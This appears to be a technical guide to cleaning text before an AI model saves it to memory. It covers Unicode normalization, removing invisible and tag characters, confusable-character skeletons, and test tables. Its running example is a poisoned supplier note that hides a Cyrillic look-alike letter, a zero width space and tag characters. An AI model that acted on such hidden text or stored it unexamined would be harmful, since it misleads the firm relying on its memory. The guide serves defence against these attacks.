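Amounts, dates and account numbers need exact comparison, since the table merges 1 with l and 0 with O. The mixed-number test is the useful one for them. Ordinary notes don't need skeletons of their own, and using skeletons to find duplicate notes would treat "B10" and "BIO" as the same. But software can search a note's skeleton for the skeletons of approved names, which would find the false Pavé in the middle of a sentence. The search should match whole words only. The skeleton of "Sam" is "Sarn", so a firm with a contact called Sam would otherwise get a warning about every note that mentions the Canadian city of Sarnia.

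## Putting the steps in order and testing them

Normalization, deletion and the skeleton each change the text that the next step receives, so their order affects the result. The pass below takes text from the extractor and returns a stored copy, a comparison key and a log of what it removed.

```
prepare(text):
    s = replace_invalid(text)     # stray surrogates, noncharacters, private use, control codes
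    s = NFC(s)
    s = delete_unwanted(s)        # tag characters outside flags, stray zero width spaces, ...
    s = check_selectors(s)        # keep variation selectors in listed pairs
    s = check_context(s)          # U+034F, then the two joiners
    stored = NFC(s)
    if stored is empty or can_combine_backwards(stored[0]):
        hold the entry for a person
    key = NFKC_Casefold(stored)
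    return stored, key, log
```

Here is the Pavé note after each step, with unusual code points in angle brackets:

```
input            P<0430><200B>ve<0301> sells tile by the m². Pay within 14 days.<40 tag characters>
replace_invalid  P<0430><200B>ve<0301> sells tile by the m². Pay within 14 days.<40 tag characters>
NFC              P<0430><200B>v<00E9> sells tile by the m². Pay within 14 days.<40 tag characters>
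delete_unwanted  P<0430>v<00E9> sells tile by the m². Pay within 14 days.
check_selectors  P<0430>v<00E9> sells tile by the m². Pay within 14 days.
check_context    P<0430>v<00E9> sells tile by the m². Pay within 14 days.
NFC (stored)     P<0430>v<00E9> sells tile by the m². Pay within 14 days.
key              p<0430>v<00E9> sells tile by the m2. pay within 14 days.
```

The note shrinks from 88 code points to 46 and from 213 bytes to 49, and the log lists 41 deletions. The Cyrillic letter remains, but if the assistant saves the supplier's name in its own field, the skeleton comparison on that field detects it.

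A store with many Chinese, Japanese or Korean names needs one more step before the first NFC. It can replace each CJK compatibility ideograph with the ordinary ideograph and its variation selector. This has to happen first because NFC converts compatibility ideographs to ordinary ones without adding the selector, which erases the distinction.

### What goes wrong in another order

The text needs a second NFC pass after zero width characters are deleted. If a zero width space separates the e of "café" from its accent, deleting it leaves `0063 0061 0066 0065 0301`, and only a second NFC pass turns that into the usual spelling. The first pass is still necessary because the context rules for joiners assume NFC text.

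**Filtering before folding.** A filter that looks for `password:` misses "password：blue42", where the colon is the full-width U+FF1A. NFKC turns that colon into an ASCII one, so the filter has to search the NFKC-normalized key. This matters even if the stored copy stays in NFC, because an answering model's tokenizer may apply NFKC later.

The filter's own word list needs the same folding, because an entry of "IBAN" in capitals never matches a lowercase key. Developers should fold only plain words and write regular expressions by hand, because case folding turns `\D`, which matches anything except a digit, into `\d`, which matches only digits.

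When software computes the skeleton from the key instead of the stored copy, the key's NFKC step changes the skeleton of "ſteve" from "fteve" to "steve", and its case folding affects far more names. For example, the stored copies of "B10" and "BIO" both have the skeleton "BlO", but their keys have the skeletons "blO" and "bio", which no longer match.

It is better to compute skeletons from the stored copy and compare the keys separately, which still matches "ſteve" with "steve". The keys also match when names differ only in capitals, but software can ignore those matches if the two NFC texts are equal in lower case.

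Merging repeated joiners before deleting zero width spaces can change a word's meaning. Suppose the Persian word for "a letter" contains a zero width space between two non-joiners, `200C 200B 200C`. If the software merges first, it finds no repeats. Deleting the space then leaves two adjacent non-joiners, the context rule rejects both, and the word becomes "names of". If the software deletes the space first, it can merge the two non-joiners into one and keep it.

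The cleaning pass should run on the whole text before any splitting. If a retrieval system cuts a Persian document just after that non-joiner, the non-joiner has no letter after it, so the rule deletes it, and rejoining the passages gives "names of". A program that receives text in pieces can also cut an emoji between its two UTF-16 surrogates, and `replace_invalid` would then turn the emoji into two replacement characters.

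**Joining passages afterwards.** Two strings in NFC can form one that is not:

| End of the first string | Start of the second | NFC of the joined text |
|---|---|---|
| `1100` (Korean consonant) | `1161 11A8` (Korean vowel and final consonant) | `AC01`, the syllable 각 |
| `16D63` (Kirat Rai vowel sign) | `16D68` (Kirat Rai vowel sign) | `16D6A`, a third vowel sign |

The pass holds an entry if its first code point has a combining class above zero or an NFC_Quick_Check value other than "yes". A check for an initial combining mark would miss entries that start with U+1161 or U+16D68, which Unicode classifies as letters with a combining class of zero.

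The Unicode Consortium gives a method for normalizing only the area around the join between two strings. The software normalizes from the last stable code point in the first string up to, but not including, the first stable code point in the second.

### Where the pass runs

The pass should run after every decoding step, including the decoding of HTML character references and JSON escapes. Memory tool calls often arrive as JSON, where `\u200B` is six ASCII characters until a parser decodes it. But decoding should not be part of the pass, because a second run would decode the text again. For example, a web page about HTML may display the text `&#x200B;`, and decoding that text again would create an invisible character that the page never contained.

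An assistant runs the pass on the source text and again on the candidate entry. The second run should be inside the function that writes to the store, so that every channel goes through it. Python has the kind of gap this avoids. As paultendo notes, it applies NFKC to identifiers in source code but not to strings passed to `getattr()`, which looks up the same names at runtime.

The Unicode Consortium describes two strategies for treating equivalent spellings alike. The first is to have every component respect the equivalence. An assistant can't rely on this, since several common tokenizers give the two spellings of é different tokens. The second is to normalize or reject text as it comes in and have every component preserve the chosen form.

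One version of the second strategy also marks normalized text. Components normalize anything without a mark and reject marked text that isn't normalized. A memory store can do this by saving the version of the pass with each entry. When it retrieves an entry, it runs the pass again and compares the result with the stored text. If they differ and the entry is marked with the current version, something changed the entry without using the write function, so the store should raise an alert rather than silently repair it.

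Queries need the same treatment. Suppose the bookkeeper copies the supplier's name from the web page into the search box. The query has the zero width space and the separate accent, and the cleaned entry has neither, so cleaning only the entries makes this search fail. The embedding model should receive the query cleaned in the same way as the stored copy, and the keyword index should receive the query's key. The same applies to requests to update or forget a memory, because they often look up an entry by its text.

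Cleaning also shifts positions in the text, which matters for memories that record where in a document a fact came from. The Unicode Consortium gives an example of two equivalent texts. The first has two code points (an angstrom sign and a semicolon), and the second has three (A, a combining ring and a Greek question mark). Position 1 in the first corresponds to position 2 in the second, but position 1 in the second, between the A and its ring, has no counterpart in the first. A store that cites positions should therefore keep the version of the text they refer to and record which version it is.

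### Old entries and new Unicode versions

Entries saved before the pass existed need to go through it once, but overwriting them immediately would destroy evidence. A cautious way to migrate them is to copy the old store, run the pass without saving the results, and sort the entries by what would change. Most changes will probably involve separate accents and soft hyphens, which need no review. A person should read any entry that contains tag characters outside a flag emoji, and check its source page if the page still exists.

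After saving the cleaned copies, the firm has to recompute the embeddings of the changed entries and build keys for all of them. Cleaning can't repair an entry if the model that wrote it decoded hidden text and saved it in ordinary letters. For entries from the same source as a suspicious one, the only useful check is whether the visible page supports them.

If the old system stored NFKC text, some of the damage is easy to find. NFKC turns ½ into 1⁄2 with the fraction slash U+2044, which people rarely type, so a search for two or more digits followed by U+2044 will find most doses like "21⁄2" that were once 2½. A "105" that was once 10⁵ looks the same as any other 105, so the firm has to go back to the source.

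New versions of Unicode cause a different problem, because a cleaner with older data treats newly added characters as unassigned. The Unicode Consortium (2026) released version 18.0 on 16 September with new currency symbols for the Maldivian rufiyaa (U+20C2), the UAE dirham (U+20C3) and the Omani rial (U+20C4). The ICU library added support 41 days later, on 27 October. If a cleaner with older data replaces unassigned characters with U+FFFD, "U+20C3 500" becomes an amount in an unknown currency. The log should therefore record the original code point so that an upgrade can restore it.

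Upgrading the library affects the three stored strings differently:

| String | What an upgrade can change | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stored copy in NFC | only entries with characters that the old version had not assigned | run the pass again on those entries |
| NFKC_Casefold key | those entries, and any with characters whose default-ignorable status changed | rebuild all keys |
| Skeleton | any entry, because a character's prototype can change | rebuild all skeletons |

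The store can find the affected stored copies using a distinction from the Normalization Process for Stabilized Strings. An entry is safe if it is normalized and has no unassigned characters. An entry that isn't normalized needs repair, and a normalized entry with unassigned characters has to wait for newer Unicode data.

The Unicode Consortium requires software that adopts new data files to migrate its stored skeletons. During a gradual upgrade, some of a firm's servers may run the old version while others run the new one, so their skeletons may not match. The firm can write the new skeletons to a separate column and switch to that column once it has upgraded every server.

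### The expected result for each class

This table gives the expected output of five operations for short test strings. "Table alone" means looking up each character in confusables.txt without the other steps of the skeleton algorithm.

| Class | Test string | NFC | NFKC | NFKC_Casefold | Table alone | Full skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter and separate accent | `0065 0301` | `00E9` | `00E9` | `00E9` | unchanged | unchanged |
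| Accented letter | `00E9` | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | `0065 0301` |
| Canonical duplicate (Greek question mark) | `037E` | `003B` | `003B` | `003B` | `003B` | `003B` |
| Superscript 2 | `00B2` | unchanged | `0032` | `0032` | unchanged | unchanged |
| Full-width colon | `FF1A` | unchanged | `003A` | `003A` | `003A` | `003A` |
| Styled digit (bold 1) | `1D7CF` | unchanged | `0031` | `0031` | `006C` | `006C` |
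| Long s | `017F` | unchanged | `0073` | `0073` | `0066` | `0066` |
| Capital I | `0049` | unchanged | unchanged | `0069` | `006C` | `006C` |
| Homoglyph (Cyrillic а) | `0430` | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | `0061` | `0061` |
| Foreign digit (Bengali 4) | `09EA` | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | `0038` | `0038` |
| No-break space | `00A0` | unchanged | `0020` | `0020` | `0020` | `0020` |
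| Tag characters, assigned or not | `E0041`, `E0002` | unchanged | unchanged | deleted | unchanged | deleted |
| Zero-width characters | `200B`, `200C`, `200D`, `2060`, `FEFF` | unchanged | unchanged | deleted | unchanged | deleted |
| Bidirectional override before "ab" | `202E 0061 0062` | unchanged | unchanged | `0061 0062` | unchanged | `0062 0061` |
| Variation selectors | `FE0F`, `E0100` | unchanged | unchanged | deleted | unchanged | deleted |
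| Soft hyphen, combining grapheme joiner | `00AD`, `034F` | unchanged | unchanged | deleted | unchanged | deleted |
| Hangul filler | `3164` | unchanged | `1160` | deleted | a filler remains | deleted |
| Escape code, annotation character, private use, blank braille | `001B`, `FFF9`, `E000`, `2800` | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

The row for the bidirectional override shows whether a skeleton function uses display order. The override reverses "ab" on screen, so the full algorithm returns "ba". An implementation returns "ab" if it has only the four basic steps or takes the permitted shortcut for text without Hebrew or Arabic letters. If a library returns "ab", a page's author could use an override to make its skeletons differ from what readers see.

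The results in the last two columns depend on the version of confusables.txt, so a test suite should read them from the file that the library uses. "Unchanged" in these columns doesn't mean that a character has no look-alikes. For *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo scanned 23,317 code points permitted in identifiers across 230 fonts. The 793 characters come from 96 scripts, and nearly half are vertical strokes from obscure scripts. The scan measured similarity by computer, so people might not confuse every pair, but a store that checks payee names could add some of these characters to its own table.

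A library that changes the table in this way can still conform to UTS #39 if it publishes a precise list of the mappings it added or removed. A reviewer can ask the supplier for that list and adjust the expected results to match.

### Testing the whole pass

A developer can test the pass with the invisible characters from the table. If the developer inserts any of them between "pass" and "word", the stored copy should be plain "password". An entry of only tag characters should become empty, and the pass should hold it instead of saving a blank memory.

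**Idempotence.** Running the pass on its own output should change nothing. This can fail when one rule keeps a character because of a neighbour that a later rule deletes. An example is `0071 0307 034F FE0F`, which is a q, a dot above, a combining grapheme joiner and a variation selector. If the software checks the joiner first and counts every nonspacing mark as a combining mark, it keeps the joiner because there is a mark on each side, then deletes the selector. On the second run, the joiner has a mark on only one side, so the software deletes it. Checking selectors first avoids this.

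A developer can test every string built from a small set of characters instead of guessing which combinations cause trouble. Twenty representative characters make 160,000 four-character strings, and a computer can quickly run each one through the pass twice.

The process that builds the key should be idempotent too, and ㎒ is a good test. If the software lowercases text before applying NFKC, the first run turns ㎒ into "MHz" and the second turns that into "mhz".

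The full skeleton is not idempotent, because it puts text in display order every time it runs. The Consortium promises idempotence only for the basic four steps. For example, the Hebrew word אב ("father") is stored as `05D0 05D1`. Its full skeleton is `05D1 05D0`, and the full skeleton of that is `05D0 05D1` again. An idempotence test on the full function should use only left-to-right text.

**Legitimate multilingual text.** These strings test whether the pass damages ordinary writing:

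| Text | Input | Expected stored copy |
|---|---|---|
| Persian "a letter" | `0646 0627 0645 0647 200C 0627 06CC` | unchanged |
| "Sri" in Sinhala | `0DC1 0DCA 200D 0DBB 0DD3` | unchanged |
| "rally" in Bengali | `09B0 200D 09CD 09AF 09BE 09B2 09BF` | unchanged |
| "Việt" from a Mac file name | `0056 0069 0065 0323 0302 0074` | `0056 0069 1EC7 0074` |
| Devanagari letter qa | `0958` | `0915 093C` |
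| Japanese name character with a selector | `845B E0100` | unchanged |
| Flag of Scotland | `1F3F4 E0067 E0062 E0073 E0063 E0074 E007F` | unchanged |
| 10⁵ | `0031 0030 2075` | unchanged |

The Bengali word fails under rules A1, A2 and B alone. UTS #39 gives more advanced implementations two further patterns for joiners that usually make a visible difference, and the second one accepts it:

```
/$L ZWNJ $V $L/
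/$L ZWJ $V $L/
```

The Persian word also needs a test of the key. The words for "a letter" and "names of" should have the same key but different stored copies, so that a search finds both and the model can still tell them apart. The tests should also include real entries in every language the firm's customers use, since a list like this covers only the failures that somebody thought of.

**Unicode's own test file.** NormalizationTest.txt checks the normalizer inside the pass. Go's *ucd test*, part of the Go programming language, documents the format. Each line has five columns, which hold a source string and its NFC, NFD, NFKC and NFKD forms:

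`1E0A;1E0A;0044 0307;1E0A;0044 0307;`

Here the source is Ḋ, and the two D forms split it into a D and a dot above. If the columns are c1 to c5, a correct normalizer satisfies these equations on every line, as Rust Digger's *normalization test* quotes them from the file:

```
c2 = NFC(c1) = NFC(c2) = NFC(c3)
c4 = NFC(c4) = NFC(c5)
c4 = NFKC(c1) = NFKC(c2) = NFKC(c3) = NFKC(c4) = NFKC(c5)
```

NFD and NFKD have matching equations, which makes 20 comparisons per line for all four forms.

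Part 1 of the file lists every character that changes under at least one form. A second rule requires every other assigned code point to stay the same under all four, and *ucs normalize tests*, from the text editor Emacs, implements this check. The rule covers U+200B and the tag characters, so a normalizer that deletes them fails the official test. Developers should therefore run the file against the plain NFC and NFKC functions and not against `prepare`, which deletes such characters on purpose. A library that advertises NFKC but fails only on invisible characters is probably applying NFKC_Casefold or a custom rule.

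The test file must match the library's Unicode version. Go's test uses the file for the Unicode version that Go supports. The copy on Rust Digger is from version 13.0.0, which predates the Kirat Rai letters in the joining example, so a normalizer could get them wrong and still pass. Debian's *normconf.cpp* also includes test cases that ICU's developers wrote and the official file lacks.

### Checks in existing software

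paultendo's survey of software that detects look-alike text covers browsers, compilers, sign-up forms, a chat server and a naming system for the Ethereum blockchain, but no assistant or memory library. Some of these systems still have parts that a memory store could copy:

| Software | What it checks | What a memory store would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | domain names, with a 13-step policy and skeletons of popular sites | rules for free text |
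| Ethereum Name Service | names, in NFC first and then for look-alikes in a separate step | rules for free text |
| namespace-guard | short names in web addresses, in NFKC and against a list of Latin look-alikes | an NFC copy that keeps 10⁵ |
| AWS's sample functions | chat prompts, for tag characters only | every other row of the table |
| Promptfoo's scanner | text files, for hidden characters | a check when the assistant saves a memory |

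The Ethereum Name Service comes closest to the order recommended here, because it normalizes text to NFC and then checks for imitations without rewriting the name. However, its names are much more restricted than notes. paultendo's own library, namespace-guard, rejects a name that contains a look-alike instead of correcting it, which suits account names and tags. Its tables are Latin-only, so it would miss a Greek supplier's name disguised with Cyrillic letters.

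A widely used table may still need local corrections. The developer of libu8ident, a library for identifiers in C and C++, is quoted by paultendo as calling the default list "extremely buggy" and reporting at least seven exceptions for ASCII and twelve for Greek. A firm that adopts such a library should run its customers' names through it and count the false warnings.

A developer can test how a memory library handles invisible characters even if its documentation doesn't mention them. The developer saves each string from the tables above through the library's normal write function, then reads the entry's code points directly from the database, since a web page or terminal would hide the difference. If the library uses a model to rewrite memories, the test should bypass that model where possible, because the model might drop a tag character from one summary and keep it in the next. The developer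 should then search for each entry with both the original and the cleaned spelling to check whether the library treats queries the same way as entries.
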